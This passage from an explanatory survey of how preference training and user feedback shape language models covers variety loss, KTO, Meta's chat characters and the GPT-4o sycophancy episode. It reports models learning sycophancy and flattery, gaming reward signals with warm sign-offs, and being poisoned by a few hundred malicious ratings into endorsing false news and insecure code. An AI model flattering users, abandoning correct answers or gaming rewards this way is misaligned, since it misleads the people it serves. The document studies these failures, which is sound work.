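Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on tasks with checkable answers. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the Olmo models' loss of variety remained for following precise instructions, 57% to 64% for mathematics and under 10% for one programming test. On other tasks, the narrowing made voting less useful. Voting is a common way to improve accuracy by sampling many answers and taking the most frequent. Of two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, the one whose correct answers were twice as varied gained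 15% from voting, and the other gained 7%. On questions about popular misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the models kept repeating the misconception. A user who asks such a model again to check an answer may get the same false answer in different words.

The loss of variety is hardest to defend on questions without a correct answer. The Think model lost 78% of its variety on PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics. Karouzos and colleagues note that their measures can't show which viewpoints were lost. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* describes a related problem for researchers who hope to use language models in place of human participants.

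### Getting variety back

Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable, is the simplest option but a poor one. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites evidence that a higher temperature adds more incoherence than novelty.

Zhang and colleagues instead change the request, asking the model for several replies and a probability for each, a method called verbalized sampling. They reason that the most typical answer to "tell me a joke" is one stock joke, while the most typical answer to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied set. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as direct prompting, with larger gains in larger models. The basic version lowered quality somewhat, especially in smaller models.

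People who compared pairs of outputs also found that variety rose, but part of the gain came from simply asking for a list. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated the difference between jokes at 1.83 with ordinary prompts, 2.93 when the prompt asked for a list and 3.01 when it also asked for probabilities. For poems and stories, asking for probabilities made more difference than asking for a list.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is used cannot fix the loss of variety on their own. They tested one such change, stopping the Think models from reasoning before they answered, which lowered accuracy and restored almost no variety. That result doesn't rule out better prompts. Verbalized sampling, a prompting method, kept about two thirds of the base model's variety in Tülu 3 after DPO, which means much of the variety that looks lost is still in the model.

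Other researchers change the training. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for exploring unfamiliar word choices, and reports more varied output with about the same alignment quality as ordinary RLHF. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists methods that keep rare but good replies when selecting comparisons, give unusual answers more weight, or reward novelty and surprise directly. *CreativityNeuro* instead adjusts a finished model's weights, which cut the share of its ten most frequent words by about ten percentage points.

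### Does confident wording raise the ratings of false answers?

If raters favour text that is easy to read, they may prefer a smooth false answer to an awkward true one. The HelpSteer result is the closest evidence from people, because it compares replies that raters considered equally correct. It may understate the effect, because the correctness ratings are also human judgements. If polished wording makes a false statement seem true, matching the pairs on correctness removes that part of the effect. But predictable wording need not sound confident, since "I'm not entirely sure" is a very common phrase. The analysis also does not separate out the pairs in which both replies were wrong.

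Fein and colleagues found that reward models prefer blunt wrong answers over hedged ones, which is better evidence about confidence itself. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines length, lists, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user, and traces reward models' errors on these features to imbalances between chosen and rejected replies in their training data. This makes it plausible that the preference for blunt answers also began with raters, but a reward model can exaggerate a weak pattern or pick up one that no rater intended.

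*BA-DPO* (2026) describes a way to separate these possibilities. It gives 60 simulated annotators known biases, trains a policy on their choices, and measures how much of each bias the policy learns. The same design would work for confident wording, but it would still need a companion experiment in which people rate blunt and hesitant versions of the same false answer without being able to look it up. None of these studies ran that experiment, so it is likely but not directly established that confident wording makes people rate false answers higher.

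RLHF can also make a model's confidence a less reliable sign that it is right. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. *RLHF Deciphered* reports that pretrained models are often well calibrated but may lose that calibration after RLHF, as their probabilities shift towards the most likely answers. If that happens, a traveller who takes the assistant's certainty about her hotel room as a sign that it has checked is relying on a weaker signal than the base model's probabilities.

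## Using the feedback of the people being served

Votes were too rare for Jaques and colleagues to train on, but a service with millions of users gets plenty of them at almost no cost. User feedback may also carry information that AI models cannot detect, as *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) claims in its title.

### How a user's rating differs from a rater's choice

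Very few users rate anything, and those who do are not typical. Users of the Meta AI chatbot could press and hold a reply and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of replies received one. The hearts clustered in conversations where people bonded with the chatbot, asked for recommendations or worked on personal writing, and they often came with a friendly goodbye. Many good replies received no heart.

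A user also normally sees only one reply, so her rating is not a comparison. Her tendency to give a thumbs up can be split into two parts:

tendency(x,y) = a(x) + q(x,y)

The first part, a(x), depends on the situation, such as the user's mood, what she is doing and how far the conversation has got. The second, q(x,y), depends on how good the reply is for that situation. When a rater compares two replies to the same input, a(x) is the same for both and cancels out, but when different users rate single replies to different inputs, a(x) stays in the data. A model can then predict thumbs fairly well by recognising situations in which people tend to give them, without learning much about replies.

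An assistant can also use each person's feedback to adapt to that person. Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) describe a system that does this in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*. It scores the user's next message by keywords. Words like "incorrect" and "redo" count against the previous reply, and "thanks" counts in its favour. The score adjusts a list of numbers stored for that user, which helps determine which of her past preferences go into the prompt. The language model doesn't change. With simulated users, the system completed about as many tasks as a strong alternative, with less effort from the users.

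Most developers who train on ratings instead pool them across users and train one shared model. That model can still learn to treat people differently according to what they write, and experiments with simulated users who can be manipulated show how harmful this can be.

### Predicting the heart

One way to turn user ratings into a reward is to train a classifier that predicts them. Han and colleagues built theirs from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It reads up to ten turns of conversation and the latest reply, and gives a probability p that the user will add a heart. The loss is

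with a heart: −log p

without a heart: −log(1 − p)

Hearts were so rare that a classifier could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. The researchers therefore made replies with hearts 10% of the million training examples. If they chose the examples of each kind at random, this multiplied the odds of a heart by about 111, so a prediction of 50% corresponds to a real chance of about 0.9%. This oversampling does not change which reply to a given message scores highest, which is what mattered here because training picked the best of four replies to each prompt.

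Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three used a helpfulness reward and a safety reward based on annotators' judgements, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the two versions trained on hearts received 9.7% and 28% more hearts than the version that wasn't. The usual rate is about one heart per 1,000 replies, so the larger increase is only about three extra hearts per 10,000 replies.

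But the helpfulness score fell as the weight on hearts rose, and the safety score fell by a similar amount in both versions. The most visible change in the replies was a more positive, bubbly tone. With too much weight on hearts, the model began to close its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!", imitating the kind of goodbye that users tended to reward.

The classifier predicted hearts well. For ten earlier models, none of them trained on hearts, the average score it gave their responses to a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta later measured. It is less clear whether hearts reflect a benefit to the user. Han and colleagues chose them partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week. But someone who already likes chatbots would probably both give more hearts and keep using the chatbot,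 and continued use is a doubtful measure of benefit.

The classifier also penalised justified refusals, because people rarely respond well to being refused. Removing such examples from the training data helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to offset this bias. OpenAI has also used ratings as one reward among several. According to its *expanding on sycophancy*, the GPT-4o update of April 2025 added a reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down.

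### Kahneman–Tversky optimisation

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can also train the policy directly, without a classifier. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, named after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point.

As in DPO, the score of a reply is its log ratio against the reference model:

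r(x,y) = log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

KTO compares this score with a reference point z, which is the policy's overall KL divergence from the reference model. The loss for one rated reply is

thumbs up: loss = w₁ [1 − sigmoid(β(r − z))]

thumbs down: loss = w₂ [1 − sigmoid(β(z − r))]

where w₁ and w₂ are weights. Set both to 1 and β to 0.1. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so r and z are both zero and either loss is 0.5. If the policy doubles the probability of a reply with a thumbs up, r rises to 0.69 and the loss falls to about 0.48. But if z rises by 0.69 as well, the loss goes back to 0.5. The policy therefore gains nothing by drifting away from the reference model in general. It has to find what sets the liked replies apart.

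The program estimates z, because calculating it exactly would require many new samples from the policy. It pairs each input in a batch with the reply to a different input and averages the log ratios of these mismatched pairs. If the average is negative, it uses zero instead.

The weights correct for unequal numbers of thumbs up and thumbs down. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the liked replies between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the disliked ones. With one thumbs up for every ten thumbs down, each thumbs up should count 10 to 15 times as much as each thumbs down. This differs from prospect theory, in which a typical person feels a loss more than twice as strongly as an equal gain. The researchers suggest that producing good replies matters more than avoiding bad ones on most benchmarks, and that a developer trying to prevent toxic replies might want the opposite balance.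 They acknowledge that a theory of monetary gambles almost certainly doesn't describe how people judge text.

KTO handles mistaken ratings differently from DPO. The strength of its push on the policy is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the value of the sigmoid. The push is largest at s = 0.5 and approaches zero at both ends, so at s = 0.01 it is only about a twenty-fifth of the maximum. DPO pushes hardest on the comparisons that the policy gets most wrong, but in KTO a thumbs up for a reply that the policy has made extremely unlikely has almost no effect. This is useful if the user pressed the wrong button, but harmful if she was one of the few people to recognise an unusual but correct answer.

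When users disagree, KTO with equal weights favours the majority. Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A and 40% prefer B. With β = 0.1, the best policy under DPO still writes B more often than A if the reference model is more than about 58 times as likely to write B. KTO pushes the policy towards A however likely each reply is under the reference model. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that many theories of fairness would reject a rule that always follows the majority's preference.

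In their experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. The test closest to real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings kept only one reply for each input, which removed 72% of the data. An AI judge preferred the resulting model's replies to the dataset's own in 63% of cases, compared with 60% for DPO trained on complete pairs. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly four points, so the two methods did about equally well. However, the researchers made these ratings from an existing preference dataset by treating chosen replies as liked and rejected ones as disliked. The results therefore show that KTO does not need pairs, but not that ratings from ordinary users, who choose when to vote, are as informative.

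### Learning from the next message

Most users never press a feedback button, but many send another message, which may reveal what they thought of the last reply. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on such messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with language models. They had an AI model classify 10,000 follow-up messages, and it labelled 82% neutral, 17% negative and only 1% positive. In a manual check, most of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous reply.

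For the full dataset, the AI model graded each follow-up message that expressed a reaction:

1. The user rejects the reply.
2. The user corrects an error.
3. The user engages with the reply, for example by asking a related question.
4. The user says she is satisfied.

Peng and colleagues discarded most neutral messages, but counted about 12,000 as positive because they closely resembled a positive message from the same user within two turns. This left 186,000 examples. The reward model estimates the probability that the grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the loss adds up the errors on these three yes-or-no questions. The score is

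R = 1 + P(grade > 1) + P(grade > 2) + P(grade > 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reply scores 2.6.

Users also complained when a model had rightly refused a request. The AI model found 572 such complaints, only 0.3% of the data. On test questions that a model ought to refuse, the smaller of two reward models preferred the refusal 90% of the time when these complaints were corrected and 29% when they were not. But on harmless questions, the corrections reduced how often it preferred the helpful answer to the refusal from 97% to 72%. A few hundred ratings that all favor the same behavior can evidently change a reward model's preferences substantially, for better or worse.

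The larger reward model, with 8 billion parameters, was right 69.7% of the time on the hardest part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model can ignore an attractive style. The best of eight established reward models was right 62.8% of the time. Peng and colleagues suggest that this is because people in real conversations object to long answers that are wrong. The model was worse than the best rival at predicting which of two replies people prefer, at 62.5% compared with 64.6%. With the amount of data held constant, examples from ten times as many users produced a better reward model, which is an advantage of user feedback over a small team of raters.

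When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with their reward model, its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. A conventional reward model raised it to 60.4. Both gains came from DPO on replies that the Llama model wrote during training. DPO on replies collected beforehand reached only 58.6.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found less benefit in similar data. Most negative feedback followed an unsatisfying answer, but training on it improved results on one benchmark, MTBench, and not on a harder one. Having a strong model revise a weak model's answer using the user's complaint was not necessarily better than having the strong model answer from scratch. The two studies are compatible if complaints are more useful for training a reward model, which can then score new replies, than for repairing old ones.

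In a follow-up message, users can still report only what they have noticed. If a model offers a traveller a room that doesn't exist and the traveller replies "perfect, thank you", the model's response gets the top grade.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Nie and colleagues give an unusually detailed account of user feedback in a working product. Meta built 15 versions of the model behind its chat characters between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after. The characters are meant for entertainment and companionship, and the stated goal was to make people engage with them more.

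For each version, Meta sampled conversations from the current model, filtered them for privacy and safety, and limited any one character to 3% of the sample. Annotators then chose the more engaging of two replies. Some judged finished conversations, while others chatted with the character and judged as they went. Their choices trained the main reward model. Meta trained the policy with supervised fine-tuning, a small amount of DPO and then reinforcement learning.

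Separate classifiers predicted five things a user might do after a reply: continue the conversation within ten minutes, add a heart, give a thumbs up, give a thumbs down or write a comment. Only the predictions for continuing and for a thumbs up were reliable enough to keep. Meta used these two to help choose which generated replies went into the fine-tuning data.

The annotators' preferences were also hard to predict. In one test, three annotators judged each pair. Training barely improved the main kind of reward model on single judgements, where accuracy stayed at about 59% to 60%, but raised accuracy from 67% to 71% on pairs where all three agreed. Reward models also became outdated quickly. One trained on data up to mid-November 2024 agreed with 63% of the newest choices made during live chats, but with only 55% of those in the next batch, six weeks later.

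For the final test, Meta gave randomly chosen users the new version for a week and compared them with users who had the previous version. Engagement breadth is roughly the share of days on which a user took part. Engagement depth is roughly the average total activity per user, counting only users who took part. The win rates in the table show how often the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the previous version's, first on prompts from real users and then on prompts from Meta's internal testing.

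| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

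Six of the eight versions raised both measures, and four raised both by more than the margin of error. Some of the gain came from pictures rather than better conversation. Version 9 introduced pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only model, and version 10 began to send them without being asked. A separate test of two models that started from the same point gives clearer evidence about the training itself. The model trained on prompts from recent conversations achieved 10.6% more depth than the one trained on older prompts.

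The characters also became much better at staying in character. In conversations designed to test this, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. But other abilities got worse. On a test of difficult mathematics, version 7 scored 50.5%, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model that Meta used as its baseline. On a programming test, it scored 66.6%, compared with 86.0% for the baseline. The mathematics score later rose to 58.7%, but the programming score fell further, to 55.8%. None of the measures shows whether the extra conversation was good for the people having it.

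### Four biases in what users do

Nie and colleagues decided against using the predictions of user behaviour directly as a reward in reinforcement learning because they had found four biases that a policy could exploit.

The first comes from delayed feedback. When a character asks a clarifying question, users tend not to react, but they may give a thumbs up to the answer that follows. The classifier therefore scores a long answer above a useful question. In the travel example, asking "Which airport do you want to leave from?" would score lower than guessing the airport, even though it leads to a better booking.

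Users also tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when people thank each other and say goodnight. The classifier learns to associate approval with pleasantries and flattery, much as Han and colleagues' model learned to send love. The policy can then get a higher score in any conversation by writing something that sounds like a warm farewell.

A third bias arises because people give thumbs at different rates in different activities, such as romantic role-play and making pictures. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half of all replies are pictures, of which 20% get a thumbs up, and half are role-play, of which 5% do. A classifier that recognised only the activity, and gave every picture the same high score and every role-play reply the same low one, would rank a liked reply above an unmarked one 67% of the time, counting ties as half, so it would look moderately accurate despite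 having no information about quality.

Finally, a user's mood carries over from earlier messages. Someone who has enjoyed the last ten may approve of a mediocre eleventh, and the classifier then learns to predict approval from the earlier messages rather than the one being rated.

The activity and the earlier mood belong to a(x), so they can't directly mislead a policy that is choosing among replies to one message. They still do harm, because a classifier that relies on them barely distinguishes between those replies. Delay and friendly endings are more dangerous, because the policy can raise its score by writing replies that affect them.

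The same problem makes one of Peng and colleagues' results harder to interpret. They found that their reward model was much better than conventional ones at separating replies users liked from replies they disliked across different conversations. Some of that advantage might come from recognising the topics and moods in which people complain.

### What went wrong with version 12

The reward model scored version 12's replies higher than version 11's on 70.7% of user prompts, which were the prompts most like its training data. On internal prompts it did so only 43.7% of the time, so by this measure the new version was worse there. When Meta released version 12 to a share of its users, breadth did not change and depth fell by 2.9%.

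Nie and colleagues diagnose overoptimisation, which is plausible, although the evidence from users is thin. The fall in depth has a margin of error of 2.7 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. Even so, the result was clearly disappointing compared with the previous version's 18.2% gain.

The failure was one reason Meta used the predictions of user behaviour only to select fine-tuning data. But Nie and colleagues don't separate the effect of those predictions from that of the annotators' reward model, so we can't conclude from version 12 that user signals caused the problem. They also blame heavy use of emoji, but they report emoji in 16.7% of version 12's replies to test prompts, down from 20.2% in version 10.

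Nie and colleagues concluded from the episode that the reward model's win rate should be kept below 65%, and ideally near 60%. The table gives this rule little support, since versions 11 and 14 both exceeded 65% on user prompts and were among the most successful. Version 12 differs from the others in the 27-point gap between its two win rates. The next largest gap was 11 points, in version 14. The researchers also treat a large gap as a warning, and the table supports this better than the 65% limit, though one failure is weak evidence for a rule.

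### Replies in the wrong language, loops and emoji

The characters also made language mistakes that a general measure of fluency would miss, because each reply could still be fluent. Some users wrote in Hindi and received replies in English, or in Hindi with an English translation they hadn't requested. This happened partly because the reward model favoured English replies to Hindi messages, so training on its scores encouraged the mistake.

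Meta collected new comparisons to correct this bias and added examples based on real failures to the fine-tuning data. On a test of difficult cases, replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%, and unrequested translations fell from 64.4% to 1.1%. The results were less complete on a broader measure, the share of replies in the user's language, which rose from 62% in version 13 to 86% in version 15 for Hindi, and from 58% to 98% for Spanish. The reward model that favoured English had learned from paid annotators, not from user ratings. But user ratings could have a similar effect if speakers of one language give far fewer thumbs up than speakers of another.

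Sometimes a character repeated itself until the reply reached the maximum length. Meta identified prompts that tended to trigger these loops, added a penalty for long replies and changed how training treated the marker that ends a reply. Loops in live conversations fell by 57.8%.

Stock phrases were more common. "OMG" appeared in 4.1% of replies, "LOL" in 3.3% and "mind blown" in 3.2%. Each could suit a casual chat, so neither a KL penalty nor a rater judging a single message is likely to stop them. Meta wrote a program to remove such phrases from the fine-tuning examples and the conversations used as prompts. Repetitive phrases in live conversations fell by 60%.

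Cleaning the prompts mattered because the reward model was not the only source of these habits. In one experiment, the researchers removed all emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, so emoji could not affect the reward. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training. Nie and colleagues explain that a language model imitates the style of earlier messages in a conversation, and that training can strengthen this imitation. If version 11 used many emoji, version 12 can pick up the habit from training prompts taken from version 11's conversations, even if no user or annotator ever rewarded it.

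### Users who rate strategically

The raters discussed so far were honest, though distracted, but anyone with an account can rate, and some people may want to change what the model tells everyone else. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could do this using only prompts and ratings. They trained small open models on a mixture of simulated malicious ratings and ordinary feedback, mostly using KTO.

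A few hundred malicious ratings were enough to change the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The researchers made the models more likely to endorse invented facts and false financial news, and to choose insecure computer code. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only such tests would not notice the effect.

Adding honest feedback gave little protection. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, a model still chose the false news 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the malicious ratings all shift the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ratings concern other subjects and don't counteract them. The 572 complaints about refusals in Peng and colleagues' data also had a disproportionate effect, although the users who made them were not coordinating.

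The attack was much weaker when the models answered in their own words. Insecure code still appeared in 60% of answers, but the invented facts and false news hardly appeared until there were very many malicious ratings. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, only 16% of open-ended answers contained the planted content. It seems easier to make a model do more of what it already does sometimes than to teach it something new. Hillel and colleagues describe the results with DPO as comparable to those with KTO, but the increase on multiple-choice questions about an invented animal was far smaller, at about 11 points compared with up to 60 for KTO.

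They did not test any defence designed for this attack. They recommend auditing and filtering feedback before training on it, and they informed the major developers, but could not examine those developers' safeguards. KTO tends to ignore ratings that conflict strongly with the policy, but this evidently did not stop the attack. Limiting the number of ratings per account is an obvious precaution, but someone with many accounts could get around it. Han and colleagues kept adversarial examples in their data on hearts and relied on the separate safety reward to limit the damage. That may work against requests for dangerous content, but a safety reward is not designed to penalise a false statement about the stock market.

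## Flattery and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Suppose a traveller wrongly tells the assistant that 40 minutes is plenty of time to change planes at a large airport. The assistant can agree with her or correct her. Even if raters only slightly prefer replies that agree, training can give the assistant a strong habit of agreeing.

### How a mild preference grows

Recall that the best policy multiplies each reply's reference probability by e^(r/β). Suppose half of the reference model's replies agree with the traveller, and each of these scores 0.4 higher than a correction. Then

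odds of agreeing = (0.5 / 0.5) × e^(0.4/β)

In the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.4 means that 60 raters in 100 prefer the agreeing reply. At β = 1, the odds that the best policy agrees are about 1.5 to 1, so it also agrees 60% of the time. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.2, the odds are 7.4 to 1 and it agrees 88% of the time, far more often than raters favour agreement.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. Let A be 1 for a reply that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. Then

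change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / Z

The covariance and Z, the average of e^(r/β), are both computed over the reference model's replies. Agreement grows if the covariance is positive, meaning that agreeing replies tend to have larger weights. If corrections score 0 in the example, the covariance at β = 1 is 0.123 and Z is 1.246, so agreement rises by 9.9 percentage points, from 50% to about 60%.

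The effect depends heavily on how often the reference model already agrees with the traveller. If it agreed 1% of the time, the same gap at β = 0.2 would raise this to only 7%, because a model that already assigns high probability to a different answer produces few agreeing replies to amplify.

When the penalty is weak, training can also favor the kind of reply with the lower average score. Suppose all corrections score 0.4, while 99% of the agreeing replies score 0 and the other 1%, which are unusually charming, score 3. Corrections have the higher average, and at β = 1 agreement falls from 50% to 44%. But at β = 0.2 the policy agrees more than 99.9% of the time, almost always with one of the charming replies.

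Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they had a language model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made the result more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

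In theory, subtracting 0.4 from the score of every agreeing reply in the first example would bring agreement back to 50%. But the developer would need a program that can tell when a user is wrong and when a reply goes along with the error. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction in training, and they warn that a policy could exploit the program's mistakes.

### Do people prefer replies that agree with them?

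The first careful evidence came from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, using 23 features such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

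Sharma and colleagues also wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Much of that may have been due to a preference for fuller answers, because the model usually scored a correction that explained the error above the false reply. For the hardest misconceptions, though, it still scored the false reply higher 45% of the time. Hired workers without internet access also picked the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the result reflects how hard it is to spot a good false argument more than a wish to hear agreement.

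Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, repeated this kind of analysis on three datasets and separated warranted agreement from unwarranted agreement. Their margin is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one:

| Dataset | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | Low stakes | High stakes |
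|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (hired workers) | +10.6 | +3.4 | +12.5 | +2.9 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | +8.6 | +23.4 | +7.8 | +16.3 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | −2.3 | +1.0 | +1.8 |

Ties were the most common result in all three, and the margins were often largest where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data only weakly support the idea that people teach models to flatter. But a weak preference may still do harm. If ties split evenly, a margin of 23.4 means the more agreeable reply wins about 62% of the time, slightly more than in the airport example. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the data, so they could not measure how much of this preference a model would learn.

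The Chatbot Arena figures are the most relevant to user feedback because its voters judge replies to their own questions. Schulman asked whether the same person should write the prompts and rate the replies, and Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement makes training more sycophantic. Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement most when the claim was invalid and concerned morals or relationships. However, HH-RLHF's workers also wrote their own prompts, and the datasets differ in subjects and models. A fair test would have both the people who wrote the prompts and independent raters judge the same replies.

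### Does preference training create sycophancy?

Sharma and colleagues tracked Claude 2 during reinforcement learning and found that some kinds of sycophancy increased. But the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training had contributed. In 2026, researchers looked for the source of sycophancy in open models whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training.

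In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues ran three tests on three families of small models. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, reached a different conclusion about one of the same models, OLMo 3 7B. They asked it multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to its answer in 11 different ways. It gave up the correct answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. The measurements for OLMo 3 are:

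| Test | Base | Supervised | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer in mathematics or medicine (Yang) | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Sides with the user's opinion (Yang) | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Flatters or spares the user in personal advice (Yang) | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Drops a correct multiple-choice answer (Blank) | not tested | 12% | 32% | about the same |

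The first and last rows seem to measure the same behavior, but with objections of different strength. Yang and colleagues used four increasingly forceful rebuttals, the last of which cited sources. The supervised model already gave in to these most of the time, which left less room for an increase. Blank and colleagues used milder objections, which may have let them detect a change that the stronger rebuttals obscured.

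That change came from how the developers made half of OLMo 3's comparisons, not from a human taste for flattery. They had a large model write every chosen reply and a very small model write every rejected one, assuming that the large model's replies would be better. The large model was also 22.5 times as likely to give in to an objection, and the policy learned this difference along with the others during DPO. When Blank and colleagues trained the policy on only these comparisons, it gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they reversed the labels. Reading the comparisons one at a time would not have revealed the problem, because only 11 examples in the full dataset showed a user correcting a fact and none showed the model wrongly backing down.

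Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, suggest that researchers have been measuring two behaviours with different origins. They tested 13 versions of models from five families and compared questions on which a model had been equally sure of its answer. The first behaviour is shifting towards a wrong answer suggested in the prompt. Every base model already did this, and a professor's suggestion moved it more than an unreliable person's. The second is giving in when the user simply says the answer is wrong. Base models mostly kept their answer, but every model with further training gave in more often than its base model did.

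Preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy, and it may not be the main one. It can increase or reduce the sycophancy that earlier stages produced, depending on the comparisons. Blaming supervised fine-tuning is complicated, because human preferences could have entered its data indirectly. Yang and colleagues point out that stronger models wrote much of that data, and those models had been through preference training themselves.

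AI judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 admirable qualities that they expected to encourage agreement, and asked Claude to write a rubric for each. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that avoided "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model on each rubric and another on a rubric for the opposite quality. The models trained on the admirable qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the others. The gap is small, but it appeared for all 20 qualities and was still growing when training stopped. For 20 qualities chosen at random, the effect went in both directions.

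### What happened to GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

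Within days, OpenAI gave its first explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave more detail. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change was the additional reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down.

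OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not say what that signal measured or how much weight each reward had, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward scores agreement with a false claim 0.5 lower than a correction, and the thumbs reward scores it 1 higher. If thumbs make up 20% of the total, agreement scores 0.2 lower overall. If they make up 40%, it scores 0.1 higher, because the primary reward's weight has fallen from 80% to 60%, even though its scores are the same. With β = 0.2 and a reference model that agrees half the time, this change raises the best policy's rate of agreement from 27% to 62%.

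A reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can favour agreement even if users rate sincerely. OpenAI says that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies. Meta found that people tend to give a thumbs up at friendly endings, so such a reward may also encourage warmth regardless of the advice.

### Why the tests looked good

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on sets of questions about mathematics, programming, chat and personality. The results were generally good, but none of the tests that could decide a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

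It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their behaviour with that of users who had the old one. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users given the new model seemed to like it. That result was correct, but the test relied on the same kind of approval that training had just rewarded, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery would be expected to pass.

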